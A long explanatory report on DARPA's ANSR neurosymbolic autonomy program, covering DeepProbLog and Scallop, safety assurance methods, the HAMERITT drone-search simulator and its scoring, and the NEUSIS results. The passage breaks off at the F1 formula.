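DeepProbLog, the language that Manhaeve and colleagues developed, calculates such sums exactly. It extends ProbLog, a language for rules and uncertain facts, so that a network can supply the probabilities of the facts. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) contrasts it with semantic loss, a penalty limited to simple logical formulas about particular facts. DeepProbLog is more general because a single rule can cover every van.

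Adding the proofs' probabilities works here because no two proofs can be true together, but in other programs they can be. In one of the paper's examples, a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2) sets off an alarm, and Mary calls if she hears it (0.5). The two proofs that Mary calls have probabilities 0.05 and 0.10. Their sum, 0.15, counts the case of a burglary during an earthquake twice, and the correct total is 0.14. DeepProbLog avoids this error by turning the rules into a logical formula and then into a diagram that counts each case once.

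### How the error signal reaches the network

Suppose the correct sum is 2, which the system gave a probability of 0.34. A common measure of the error is −ln 0.34, or about 1.08. The training algorithm then has to determine which digit probabilities to change.

Write a₀, a₁ and a₂ for the probabilities of the first digit and b₀, b₁ and b₂ for those of the second. Then

Pr(sum = 2) = a₀b₂ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₀

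The derivative with respect to a₁ is b₁, or 0.6, while those with respect to a₀ and a₂ are 0.3 and 0.1. Raising the probability that the first digit is a 1 would help most, because the second digit is probably a 1.

The three probabilities must add up to one, so raising one lowers the others. Training therefore compares each digit's current probability with its share of the correct answer's probability. The proof 1 + 1 supplies 0.12 of the 0.34, or 35%, while the network gives the first digit only a 20% probability of being a 1. Training therefore raises the score for 1. It lowers the scores for 0, which has a probability of 70% but a share of 62%, and for 2, which has a probability of 10% but a share of 3%.

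From there the procedure is the same as for any other network. The chain rule links the error to the digit probabilities r, and these to the weights θ:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂r · ∂r/∂θ

DeepProbLog computes the middle factor from the logic program by storing a derivative alongside each probability and updating both at every step. For example, multiplying (p, p′) by (q, q′) gives (pq, p′q + pq′). The program works without access to the network's weights, and the network without access to the rules, so engineers can replace either part.

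On digit addition, Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a plain network that had to choose directly among the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate. After training on one-digit numbers, it could also add three-digit numbers with somewhat lower accuracy, whereas the plain network could not handle numbers of a different length. But DeepProbLog was given the rule for addition, which the plain network had to learn from examples. The comparison shows how valuable a correct rule is, but provides little evidence about tasks for which nobody can write one.

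### Cutting the number of proofs

The computation required by the exact method grows quickly. Two digits can add up to 9 in 10 ways, three digits can add up to 13 in 75 ways, and four digits can add up to 18 in 670 ways. Overlapping proofs add to the difficulty because each case must be counted only once, and this counting problem is #P-complete, a class of problems with no known efficient general method.

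*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) reduces computation by keeping only the k most probable proofs at each step. With k = 1, only 0 + 2 is kept in the example above, so the calculated probability that the sum is 2 is 0.21 instead of the exact 0.34. With k = 2, it is 0.33.

The cut also affects what the network learns. With k = 1, the only remaining proof has a 0 as the first digit, so training raises the score for 0 and lowers the score for 1. If both images actually show a 1, this moves the first image's scores the wrong way, which the exact sum would have avoided. Both methods move the second image's scores the wrong way, because a 2 there fits the likely 0 in the first. Other training examples have to correct these mistakes.

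Li and colleagues measured the time for one pass through the training data, in seconds:

| Task | DeepProbLog | Scallop, k = 10 | Scallop, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two digits | 21,430 | 185 | 72 |
| Add three digits | 30,898 | 1,430 | 71 |
| Add four digits | did not finish | 4,329 | 77 |

With four digits, DeepProbLog needed 40 days for about 4,000 examples. The cut explains only part of Scallop's advantage. No sum of two digits has more than ten proofs, so Scallop with k = 10 discards nothing on that task, yet it is over 100 times faster than DeepProbLog. That difference must come from the implementation. The effect of the cut is clearer on the four-digit task, where Scallop runs 56 times faster with three proofs than with ten. The researchers report that the speedup did not reduce accuracy on these tasks, and they recommend k = 3 as a starting point.

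Their maze game is closer to the drone's problem. A player must cross a five-by-five grid to reach a flag without touching an enemy. The network processes one cell at a time and estimates whether it contains the player, the flag, an enemy or nothing. A short program then searches for a safe path and picks the next move. The only feedback is whether the player reached the flag. The hybrid won 99.4% of games after 50 training games, while an end-to-end network won 84.9% after 50,000. The researchers point out that only the hybrid had the rules of the game. It also had the grid, and real streets are not divided into one.

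The size of the advantage can depend a lot on the baseline. Another test asks whether a dashed line connects two dots. *Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) cites Scallop's results on it as 87.4% for the hybrid and 71.4% for purely neural methods. But Li and colleagues report a gain of only 4% over the plain version of the network inside their hybrid. This comparison is fairer because it isolates the effect of the rules.

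An engineer can inspect the facts that the network passes to the program and see which ones are wrong. When Li and colleagues did this, they found that most errors came from the network. In a task about family relationships, for instance, the language network extracted only 84.69% of the relationships correctly.

Much of the remaining delay comes from hardware. Networks run on graphics processors, which do thousands of calculations in parallel, while DeepProbLog and Scallop do their reasoning on ordinary processors. Biberstein and colleagues moved the reasoning to graphics processors too, which made it 5.3 times faster than Scallop on average. They also found that keeping a single proof is enough for many programs. Skryagin, Ochs and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking, Fast and Not So Slowly*, did something similar with a different logic language. They encoded public aviation laws as rules for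 routing drones and got answers about a thousand times faster than the baseline. Speed matters for ANSR because a drone has to reason during the flight, but faster hardware only postpones the problem, since the number of possible connections in the task with the dots grows exponentially as the images get larger.

### The training loop in DARPA's solicitation

In most of these systems a person writes the rules, and training changes only the network. The Information Innovation Office sketched a more ambitious procedure that would learn the symbolic part as well. It starts with a set of primitives, which are building blocks from the domain such as equations or small pieces of program. For a drone that has to predict where vans will go, the loop might run like this:

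1. **Update from data.** Gradient-based training adjusts the network's weights so that its predictions fit the recorded movements of vans better.
2. **Search for a program.** The system looks for a combination of primitives that reproduces the same data. From "follow the road", "keep a constant speed" and "slow down before a junction", it might first choose only the first two.
3. **Score again.** The system combines this program with the network and recalculates the objective, the measure of how well training is going. If the predictions are poor near junctions, the score shows it.
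4. **Repeat.** The next round adjusts the network again and may add the rule about junctions. The loop ends when the symbolic part stops changing and, together with the network, gives the best score.

The result would be a network plus a program that an engineer can read. The office hoped the program would capture the mechanism behind the data.

DARPA offered this only as an illustration and expected many different architectures. It did not specify how to do the hardest step, the search through possible programs. With 20 primitives, there are 64 million possible six-step programs. A network can guide such a search, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, where a network proposes steps in a mathematical proof and the proof checker Lean checks that they are valid. But while Lean can establish that a proof is correct, checking a program about vans against recorded movements can only establish that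 it fits the recorded vans.

For the same reason, a program that has stopped changing can still be wrong. The loop could settle on "vans follow the road at a constant speed" because the search missed a better program, or because nobody included "reverse" among the primitives. Engineers could still read the program and notice the gap. They could also apply formal tools to it, as researchers had already done with the small learned control programs the office cited as an early success.

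## How is evidence of safety built for a hybrid system?

ANSR's assurance teams had to find out where a hybrid system provably meets its specification and how risky it is everywhere else. The Information Innovation Office wanted operators to know how large that remaining risk was.

It also pointed out that a deeply integrated hybrid can contain feedback loops. For example, the rule that vans keep to roads might make the system more confident that a grey shape is a van, and the supposed van might then make it more confident that the strip of gravel underneath is a road. Analyzing the network and the rules separately would miss this.

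### The assured region and the mission region

The solicitation contrasts the assured region with the "expected mission region", the set of conditions the drone is likely to meet.

The following example compares the two, using invented numbers. The planner chooses routes that stay at least three metres from every obstacle on its map, and engineers have proved that a wind of w metres per second pushes the drone at most 0.2w metres off course. The drone therefore always stays at least 3 − 0.2w metres from those obstacles. The wind stays below 5 m/s on 60% of flights and below 10 m/s on 95%.

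| Planned clearance | Rule | Strongest wind in which the rule provably holds | Flights covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | Stay 2 m away | 5 m/s | 60% |
| 3 m | Stay 1 m away | 10 m/s | 95% |
| 4 m | Stay 2 m away | 10 m/s | 95% |

Relaxing the rule to one metre raises coverage from 60% to 95%. Planning for four metres of clearance achieves the same coverage under the two-metre rule, but the drone then can't enter passages narrower than eight metres, where the van may be parked. The office asked for methods that could adjust either the specification or the system in this way.

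With the strict rule and the three-metre clearance, 40% of flights fall outside the assured region. If tests show that the drone breaks the rule on at most 1% of those flights, the risk over all flights is at most 0.4 × 1% = 0.4%. Enlarging the assured region reduces this risk by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of flights outside, because the flights that remain outside are in the strongest wind, where the failure rate is probably higher.

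### Translating the system into a form that tools can check

Vanderbilt's researchers work with behaviour trees, decision charts that game developers invented to control computer characters and that roboticists now also use. At each time step, the tree runs through its branches in a fixed order. Each branch returns success, failure or "still running", and that result determines which branch runs next.

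Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) added neural networks to behavior trees in *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*. In one example, a drone moves across a grid with obstacles. The tree first checks whether the drone needs a new target. If it doesn't, the tree passes the coordinates of the drone and the target to a network, which outputs a direction or "stay". The team's tool, BehaVerify, records the network's output for every possible input in a table, then passes the tree and the table to a model checker, a program that examines every state the system can reach.

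The larger grid allows 6.25 million combinations of drone and target positions, and the model checker confirmed in under 30 seconds that the drone never enters an obstacle. When the researchers substituted networks that made mistakes, the model checker produced the exact route on which the drone crashed or got stuck. Avoiding obstacles doesn't guarantee that the drone reaches its target, because it could circle forever without hitting anything. The researchers also tried to prove that the drone always reaches a reachable target, but they stopped the attempt on the larger grid after an hour.

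The table is feasible only because the network receives coordinates. Nobody could tabulate its outputs for every possible camera image, so this method covers the drone's decisions, and its perception needs other kinds of evidence.

SRI has looked for a partial substitute for the missing specification of a van. Jha's *Towards Scalable, Trustworthy, and Collaborative AI* describes checking an image network with 11.7 million parameters against CLIP, which relates images to text and has about 500 million parameters. CLIP supplies general expectations, such as that a car is probably metallic and that something with a tail is probably not a car. Engineers then test whether the smaller network has learned the same relationships. Disagreements are useful warnings. The two models may also agree because both learned the same mistake from similar pictures, so agreement is weaker evidence.

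### Components that pass on their uncertainty

If perception has not been proven correct, the components that depend on it should at least receive an estimate of how uncertain each result is. SRI's TrinityAI architecture has much in common with its TrinityNS framework for ANSR. According to Jha, each TrinityAI layer should produce a probability distribution over decisions, so that the next layer can distinguish an object classified as a van with 51% probability from one classified as a van with 99% probability.

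The system can then measure how much its layers disagree. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that two layers give to each possibility. Suppose the image network gives 70% to "van" and 30% to "skip". If a layer that considers the surroundings gives 80% and 20%, the divergence is only about 0.03. If the drone is over a building site and that layer gives 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.03, and the drone should probably look again before it reports a van. *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, a 2026 research agenda, similarly proposes letting uncertainty about perception and location carry through to symbolic reasoning and decisions.

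All this depends on the probabilities being roughly right, and Jha warns in his slides that networks can give wrong answers with high confidence when inputs are unlike their training data. To address this, SRI tests whether an input is unusual. The engineers compute a strangeness score for each image in a set of ordinary images, then compare each new image's score with those. If 4 of 999 ordinary images score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. A low p-value triggers an alarm.

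Different scores catch different kinds of unusual input, so SRI uses several. Adding them up can fail, because an unusual image might raise one score and lower another by the same amount, leaving the sum unchanged. SRI therefore tests each score separately and raises the alarm if any test detects an unusual input. More tests mean more chances of a false alarm, so each must be stricter. With five scores and an overall false alarm limit of 1%, the simplest correction allows each test 0.2%. A p-value that small requires at least 499 ordinary images for comparison.

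The method guarantees a limit on false alarms, which matters because DARPA has complained about fallbacks that interrupt missions. But a 1% false alarm rate is high for a camera. At ten frames per second, a twenty-minute flight produces 12,000 frames, so there would be about 120 false alarms if every frame were ordinary. If the drone stopped for five seconds after each one, it could spend half the flight hovering. The guarantee also does not limit how many unusual images the tests miss.

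### Statistical evidence from generated scenarios

For perception, and for the system as a whole, the main evidence has to come from tests. Engineers can write the test conditions in Scenic, a language that researchers at Berkeley helped to create. A Scenic scenario is a program that defines a probability distribution over scenes, as *Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models* (2023) explains, and a simulator runs the scenes drawn from it. A simplified program for the drone might contain these lines:

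```
param wind = Range(0, 12)
ego = new Drone at (0, 0, 30)
van = new Car on curb, with color GREY
require (distance to van) > 50
```

Each run has a different wind speed and a van at a different place on the kerb, and Scenic discards any scene in which the van is within fifty metres. Engineers don't have to write every program by hand, because the generator in *ScenicRules* (2026) can produce one from a list of manoeuvres and spatial relations. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (2024) describes a simulator that ANSR's teams also have, which varies mission scenarios.

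Suppose the drone completes 9,000 independent simulated flights without a collision. If its true collision rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/9000) ≈ 0.00033, or 0.033%

A collision rate above the bound, which is about one in 3,000 flights, would have produced at least one collision in the 9,000 flights more than 95% of the time. At the bound, a unit that flies ten missions a day could expect up to one collision every 300 days. Lowering the bound tenfold would require about 90,000 flights without a collision. A single collision in the 9,000 flights would have raised it to 0.053%, or about one in 1,900 flights.

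The bound applies only if the flights are independent. If the 9,000 flights used only 90 street layouts with 100 small variations of each, and the drone tended to succeed or fail on all variations of a layout together, they would provide little more evidence than 90 independent flights, for which the bound is 3.3%, a hundred times higher. Engineers also can't keep testing until the result looks good and then apply the formula, or correct a fault and count the earlier flights as evidence for the new version.

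Even with perfect independence, the bound holds only for the distribution the simulator draws from. Suppose the simulator contains no power lines, but one real flight in a hundred meets one, and the drone hits half of the lines it meets. Its real collision rate is then at least 0.5%, about 15 times the bound. More simulations would lower the bound without revealing the problem.

### Combining proofs and tests in an assurance case

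Testing the whole drone this way uses much of the computing time on conditions that engineers already understand. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that avoids this. The researchers work at Berkeley and two other universities. Their tool does much of what ANSR asked for, though it is unclear whether the program funded the work.

Engineers divide the system into components and write a contract for each, with an assumption and a guarantee. A position sensor's contract might guarantee that the reading is within half a metre of the true position, assuming good satellite reception. Evidence for a contract can be a set of simulated tests, a proof that the proof checker Lean has verified, or an explicit assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification. A software tool combines the evidence into an assurance case that shows which proofs, tests and assumptions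 support the final claim.

When the system needs two contracts to both hold, the tool assumes the worst case, in which their failures never coincide. If the contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. For example, bounds of 99.9% and 99.8% give 99.7%. If the pieces of evidence for the two bounds are independent of each other, the confidence levels multiply, so two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined result at 99.8%.

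The tool can also split a claim by conditions. If a condition A holds in a share P(A) of scenes, and the system is safe with probability p₁ when it holds and p₂ when it doesn't, the overall probability is

P(A) · p₁ + (1 − P(A)) · p₂

This is the calculation from the wind example, with the assured region as A. In the paper's drone study, a quadrotor flies along a wall in simulated wind. It must keep a minimum distance from the wall and floor but approach them when it is too far away, so it can't pass by staying far from both. Two sensors estimate its position, and a filter takes the median of their readings and the previous estimate.

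The researchers proved the contracts for the controllers and the filter, and assumed those for the sensors and for the drone's response to commands. Together, these contracts cover the 53% of scenes with good satellite reception and light enough wind, so all the simulation time could go to the other 47%. After eight hours, the tool could guarantee with 99.9% confidence that the drone meets its specification in at least 99.81% of scenes, compared with 99.61% for ordinary testing of the whole system at the same confidence. This lowered the upper bound on failures from 0.39% to 0.19%, about what one would expect from the skipped simulations alone, since 47% of 0.39% is 0.18%.

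The saving is useful but depends on the assumptions. If satellite readings near a tall building are worse than the manufacturer promised, the guarantee fails in the scenes that nobody simulated. Vin and colleagues also replaced the sensors with the true values plus artificial errors, as they did for the learned camera system in their other study, on automatic brakes. Neither study therefore tests how a real vision network goes wrong, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

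### Updating the risk during the flight

An assurance case written before take-off can only use a forecast of the conditions, so a team at Vanderbilt University plans to keep using the assurance argument during the mission.

Suppose, for example, that tests put the risk of a collision at 0.4% per minute outside the assured region and close to zero inside it. The drone estimates from its own measurements that there is a 10% chance the wind has exceeded the limit, so its current risk is 0.04% per minute. Gusts then raise that chance to 70% and the risk to 0.28% per minute. If the operator accepts at most 0.1% per minute, the drone should turn back as soon as the chance passes 25%.

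The decision combines a boundary from a proof, a failure rate from tests, and a live measurement. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a recent agenda, recommends this approach, in which a monitor relies on accumulated evidence rather than on a single confidence score alone. Such a monitor would still not respond to a power line that the drone cannot see, because the line changes none of the measurements.

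Researchers outside ANSR have taken the idea beyond the proposal stage. *ACCESS* (2024) presents an assurance case for an autonomous underwater vehicle that includes a claim about the reliability of its sensors. The vehicle supplies current sensor readings, and software re-evaluates the claim during the dive, whereas in a conventional assurance case the evidence would stay fixed once engineers wrote it down. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) similarly links confidence in a safety case for automated parking to operating conditions.

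The ANSR teams' published monitors are simpler. The dissertation *On Behavior Trees and their Verification* describes how an engineer can use Vanderbilt's BehaVerify to write a rule and the action that the behaviour tree should take when something breaks it. SRI has worked on monitors for driving rules, such as the rule that a car travelling above 25 mph must brake if another car is within 25 metres. The monitor gets the positions of other cars from a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. Jha reports that off-the-shelf models were not very good at this and that fine-tuning improved them considerably. Although the rule is exact, the monitor can miss a car for the same reasons that the main vision network can.

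### Are there convincing examples yet?

Although Vanderbilt University noted the lack of convincing, scaled examples of neurosymbolic AI, it expected the claims about the approach to be true for engineered systems whose developers already work with explicit models. It chose reconnaissance as its test because the task is complex, and predicted shorter training, more robustness to noise and attacks, and greater confidence in the system's performance.

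Several publications since then credit the program. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (2024), which names Vanderbilt's ANSR contract, reports that BehaVerify can check a tree with 20,000 nodes in the time a rival tool takes to check one with 200. *Shrinking POMCP* (2024) presents a planner for drone searches and thanks STR for the program's challenge scenarios. The same Vanderbilt contract helped fund *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), in which research groups compare tools that prove properties of neural networks.

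These works make real progress on the parts, but none is an assurance case for a complete reconnaissance mission. The tree with 20,000 nodes shows that the symbolic side can grow, but the drone whose tree contains a neural network operates on a grid and has its exact position. As a second example, Serbinowska and colleagues model a simplified collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The model checks the distance between two aircraft only every six seconds, so they could collide between checks, and the researchers state that it cannot support an argument that the real system is correct.

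Vanderbilt University's Dependable AI for Autonomous Systems, a related DARPA project, may come closer to testing under real conditions. Its page describes a testing framework, a small autonomous drone and methods for finding weaknesses before deployment, but doesn't report any results. Flights with a real camera would supply evidence that tests with the grid and artificial sensor errors do not.

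Collins Aerospace's contribution is the hardest to judge because DARPA did not describe the company's method when it announced the teams. *Toward Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues) describes related work at Collins that uses AI coding agents to help turn written requirements into verified software. That work was for PROVERS, a different DARPA program, so it is at most a hint of how the company approaches ANSR.

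## What missions are the systems tested on?

In ANSR's guiding mission, a soldier marks an area of interest in a city, and a drone with an effects payload surveys it on its own and builds a common operating picture. The Information Innovation Office wanted the drone to label people and vehicles and also infer their trajectories, capabilities and intent.

The published tests cover a much narrower task, which is to find particular cars in a simulated suburb within a few minutes.

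Some public descriptions of the work also sound more civilian than the solicitation. *HAMERITT*, STR's short announcement of the program's simulator, mentions search and rescue, emergency management and law enforcement. *Shrinking POMCP* presents its planner as a search-and-rescue tool, although its simulated drone looks for vehicles such as a red sedan. Other sources still describe military uses. *NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) describes searches in the same simulator as reconnaissance, and the US Military Academy at West Point, which works with SRI on TrinityNS, writes of improving "warfighter situational understanding". Finding a car is much the same problem in either case, and the missions differ in what people do once the drone has found it.

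### The simulator

HAMERITT stands for Hybrid AI Mission Environment for Rapid Training and Testing. According to *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy*, Microsoft supplied a drone simulator that builds on its earlier AirSim software and uses Unreal Engine, a video game engine, for graphics and physics. STR added the missions and the connections to the algorithm teams' software, which receives camera images, depth maps and data on the drone's movements.

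STR and Microsoft built HAMERITT because existing simulators could produce images but lacked the written background facts that the symbolic half of a hybrid system needs. Each HAMERITT scenario therefore consists of two files. The mission description contains the goal, the constraints, the likely locations of the targets and some facts about their surroundings. The simulation configuration sets the weather, the drone's sensors, and the starting position and route of everything that moves. This second file effectively contains the answers, so the test is fair only if the system can't see it.

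HAMERITT offers three kinds of mission:

- **Area search.** The drone looks for an entity of interest in one or more marked areas.
- **Route search.** The drone looks along a route, which the file represents as a chain of line segments with a search band around it. The targets may be moving.
- **Moving-target pursuit.** The drone keeps a moving target in view, distinguishes it from similar objects, and finds it again after losing sight of it. In one scene, two pedestrians chase a red car. The drone should recognise that this is unusual and follow the car.

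An area of interest is a soft constraint, because the drone may leave it to take a shorter route or get a better view. A keep-out zone is a hard constraint that the drone's flight path must not cross. Both can have a start and an end time. The designers use timed zones to make searches harder. If a target car will drive along a street between the first and second minute, they can close that street to the drone for that minute, so the drone has to find the car elsewhere on the car's route. The file can also divide an area into parts and give each a prior probability, which is the chance that it contains the target before the search begins.

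Finally, the file can describe what is near the target. A drone searching a square mile for a blue Chevrolet Impala may find several, and a fact about the surroundings can show which one is meant. HAMERITT writes such facts in a fixed form:

```
[Garage][RIGHT_OF][Car_123][Garage_color: White, Garage_number_of_doors: 1]
```

This means that a white garage with one door is to the right of the car. The relation is defined by the angle measured anticlockwise from the direction the car is facing, so a garage at about 270 degrees is on its right and one at about 90 degrees is on its left. NEXT_TO requires two objects to be within a set distance of each other, with nothing blocking the line between them. Other operators specify that one object is on top of another or that an object belongs to a group.

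EVENTUALLY means that a spatial relation will become true at some unspecified time. It is awkward to use in a short mission because, if the car has not stopped next to the garage by the end of the flight, the drone can't determine whether it is watching the wrong car or hasn't waited long enough.

The simulator can change the time of day and add snow, rain, fog, dust, wind, foliage and camera noise. Trees and buildings partly or completely hide targets, and the drone's rotation tilts its images. Even light snow can hide a car's true colour, which is a serious problem when colour is a large part of the description.

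### One mission from file to report

The example below uses HAMERITT's format and some settings from Cai and colleagues, whose drone had five minutes to search a 500-by-500-metre suburb. Their missions had several targets, up to four in the example they show, and too little time to cover every area. The example below has a single target, and its details are invented.

```
find:      Car_123, a grey SUV
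areas:     North (0.6), East (0.3), South (0.1)
relation:  [Garage][RIGHT_OF][Car_123][Garage_color: White]
keep out:  School, from 0:00 to 2:00
time:      5:00
```

The planner sends the drone to the northern area first, because the car is most likely to be there. The shortest way from there to the eastern area crosses the school, which is closed for the first two minutes, so this order also avoids a detour.

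The drone searches the northern area and finds no grey SUV. Suppose it would have noticed the car 80% of the time if the car were there. The probability that the car is there and the drone missed it is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the probability that it is in one of the other areas is 0.4. The updated probabilities are therefore:

- North: 0.12 / 0.52 ≈ 23%
- East: 0.30 / 0.52 ≈ 58%
- South: 0.10 / 0.52 ≈ 19%

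By now the school is open, so the drone flies straight over it to the eastern area. It sees two grey SUVs there, each with a white garage to its east. The first car is the match because it faces north, which puts the garage on its right. The second faces south, so its garage is on its left.

If the vision network mistakes the front of each SUV for the back, the same rule selects the wrong car.

The drone then reports the car's identity and position. Cai and colleagues' system sends reports during the flight whenever its confidence in a match is high enough, and a final report lists the best detection of each target. They count a target as found if the reported position is within five metres of the true one.

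### How the missions are scored

The office had proposed to measure the completeness, accuracy and timeliness of the common operating picture. *Shrinking POMCP* gives definitions:

- **Completeness** is the percentage of facts about the targets, such as type and location, that the picture shows correctly.
- **Accuracy** is the percentage of reports that are correct.
- **Latency** is the average time between a change in a target and the correct report of it, measured to the nearest second.

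If there are four target cars and the drone has to report the type and location of each, it has eight facts to report. If it gets six right, completeness is 75%. If it sends five reports and three are correct, accuracy is 60%. If a car drives off 100 seconds into the flight and the picture shows this at 112 seconds, the latency for that change is 12 seconds.

The measures are useful mainly in combination. A drone that reported every car in the suburb as a target could achieve high completeness but would have very low accuracy. Low latency is of little use if the drone misses most of the changes.

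Cai and colleagues use a simpler main measure, the share of targets that the drone finds. They acknowledge that it doesn't penalise false reports enough, since a target counts as found if one report of it is correct, however many others are wrong. They therefore also report precision, recall (the share of targets reported correctly) and F1, which combines the two.

### The first evaluation

The solicitation set out three separate threads for Phase 1. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* describes two for the interim evaluation, one for perception and one for manoeuvre. For this evaluation, HAMERITT generated more than 9,000 variations of area and route searches.

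In the perception thread, a path planner chose the drone's route in advance, so the teams did not have to. The route was safe and guaranteed to give the drone a view of every entity of interest. The planner used a method called a rapidly exploring random tree. It starts at the drone's position and repeatedly grows a short branch towards a random point, discarding branches that hit an obstacle, until one reaches the destination. Different random points lead to different routes, which helps when producing thousands of variations.

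In the manoeuvre thread, the simulator reported a target's true location as soon as it came into the frame of one of the drone's cameras, so the teams' systems did not have to recognise anything. The planner had to get the camera to the right place, but it could leave some of the flying to Nav2, an existing navigation package that guides the drone between the points a planner chooses. A collision-free flight in this thread is therefore partly evidence of how well Nav2 works.

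Results from the two threads don't combine easily, so only a test of the whole mission can show how many targets a complete drone would find. Suppose a planner gets the camera onto 80% of the targets, and a perception system recognises 80% of the targets on its guaranteed route. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of 64% for the complete drone. The real figure could be lower, because a planner with limited time may get worse views than the prepared route provides. It could also be higher, because a complete system can fly around a car that is hard to identify and look again.

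The many variations are also all set in one suburban neighbourhood, although they differ in the drone's position, height and route, and in the weather, foliage and camera noise. They can show that a system copes with fog there, but they provide little evidence about how it would perform in a district with different buildings, narrower streets or other kinds of vehicles.

### What the red team does

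The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory is responsible for making the tests hard. The Information Innovation Office asked the evaluator for ways to deceive the learned components and for attacks that cover the full range of conditions the drone is likely to meet.

HAMERITT can connect to the laboratory's test software and adversarial AI, but an evaluator can also attack a system using HAMERITT's ordinary settings. The evaluator could put a keep-out zone over every spot with a clear view of the car, so that the drone has to recognise it through a tree. Or they could park a car of the same type and colour just outside the area of interest to check whether the system uses the boundary at all.

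The algorithm teams have the same simulator and can train on every disturbance it offers. A tougher test would include disturbances the simulator lacks. The published descriptions of HAMERITT and the simulated searches do not list the laboratory's attacks, so outsiders can't judge how severe they were.

DARPA expects the laboratory both to evaluate the technology and to demonstrate its value for military missions. These jobs are compatible, since a drone that does well in hard tests helps demonstrate that value. But having to demonstrate value gives the laboratory some reason to prefer scenarios in which the drone does well.

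### Plans for harder missions

STR and Microsoft planned to join the two threads into complete missions, move from the suburb to a denser city, and add tasks in which the drone follows, tracks or avoids something. They also intended to generate more varied scenarios automatically with Scenic, and to send the common operating picture to TAK, a mapping system that military and civilian organisations use. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* proposes adding PX4, a widely used autopilot, to make the simulated drone fly more realistically in preparation for live flights.

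Both *Shrinking POMCP* and Cai and colleagues have since reported complete missions that ran perception and planning together, but in a simulated neighbourhood. These publications mention the city, the tracking tasks and the live flights only as plans.

### What the tests leave out

The biggest omission is that the tests don't require a system to decide what matters. HAMERITT's mission file names the target, whereas the soldier in the guiding mission supplies only an area. Someone searching for a stolen car knows what it looks like, but someone trying to learn which groups are active in a district has no such description. The cars in Cai and colleagues' benchmark come in two types and eight colours, giving 16 combinations, and the drone never has to tell a fighter from a bystander. The scene with the pedestrians chasing a car comes closest to the kind of understanding the office wanted, but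 the first evaluation covered only area and route searches.

The benchmark also makes little use of symbolic context, which was the reason for building HAMERITT. Cai and colleagues identify each target by its type, colour and area, and choose targets that these attributes identify unambiguously, so a system can succeed without checking, for example, whether a garage is on a car's right.

Before takeoff, their drone also receives a correct three-dimensional map of the obstacles and an overhead map of features such as roads and trees. They acknowledge that their system depends on accurate position data. Accurate maps and position data make obstacles much easier to avoid, but a military drone might have a map from before the last bombardment, and an enemy might be jamming its satellite navigation.

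No one in these scenarios tries to defeat the drone, either. The cars follow routes the software planned in advance, and none of the published measures rewards the drone for staying hidden. The office had envisioned multi-player role-playing games in which people could hide from the drone or lure it away, which would better test a system meant for contested cities.

The published scenarios also leave out the payload and the person who must approve its use. Reporting the wrong grey SUV in the simulator slightly lowers the drone's accuracy score, but in the guiding mission it could lead someone to approve an attack on the wrong car.

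## How well have the program's systems done in simulated missions?

The most detailed published results are for NEUSIS, Monash University's search drone. In simulated five-minute missions, it found 61.8% of its target cars on average, compared with 29.6% for a baseline made from existing components. Cai and colleagues, who built NEUSIS and ran the comparison, also tested it with some components removed or replaced. These ablation tests help show how much of the improvement came from symbolic reasoning.

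### How NEUSIS works

NEUSIS consists of a perception module called GRiD, a probabilistic world model, and a planner called SNaC.

In GRiD, a language model writes a short Python program from the description of the target, much as in VisProg and ViperGPT. For "red SUV", the program calls one neural network to find cars in the video frame, another to trace each car's outline, and classifiers to determine colour and type. A tracker links detections of the same car across frames. GRiD locates the car by converting the depth camera's reading for each pixel inside the outline into a point in space, then averaging the points. GRiD saves each program and reuses it for similar requests. The researchers did this to save computing time, but it would also leave engineers with fewer programs to check.

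The world model starts with the true map of obstacles and the probability that each target is in each area. It discards physically impossible detections, such as a car inside a wall or high above the ground. It then combines repeated sightings of the same car, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

Suppose a grey SUV stands 17 metres along a street. From far away the drone places it at 4 metres, with a typical error of 6 metres, and from nearby at 18 metres, with a typical error of 2 metres. The plain average is 11 metres, which is 6 metres off. A simple Bayesian filter weights each sighting by one over its squared error, so the near sighting counts nine times as much:

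(1 × 4 + 9 × 18) / 10 = 16.6 metres

This is only 0.4 metres off. The world model updates its estimates of colour and type similarly, and reports a car once the probability of a match is high enough.

SNaC plans at three levels. At the top, a constraint solver sets which areas to visit, in what order and for how long, since the drone can't cover all of them in five minutes. The plan depends on each area's size, its distance and its chance of containing a target. A small area nearby with a 30% chance may therefore come before a large, distant one with a 60% chance. The middle level finds a short route to the chosen area around obstacles and keep-out zones. At the lowest level, SNaC divides the area into a grid and always sends the drone to the nearest point it has not visited. When the drone finishes an area, the world model updates the probabilities and the solver runs again.

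### The scores

The success rate is the share of targets found, averaged over all missions. A report counts as correct if it is within five metres of the target. That is about the length of a car, so a report of a neighbouring car on the same driveway could count as correct.

The formula for F1 combines precision P and recall R:

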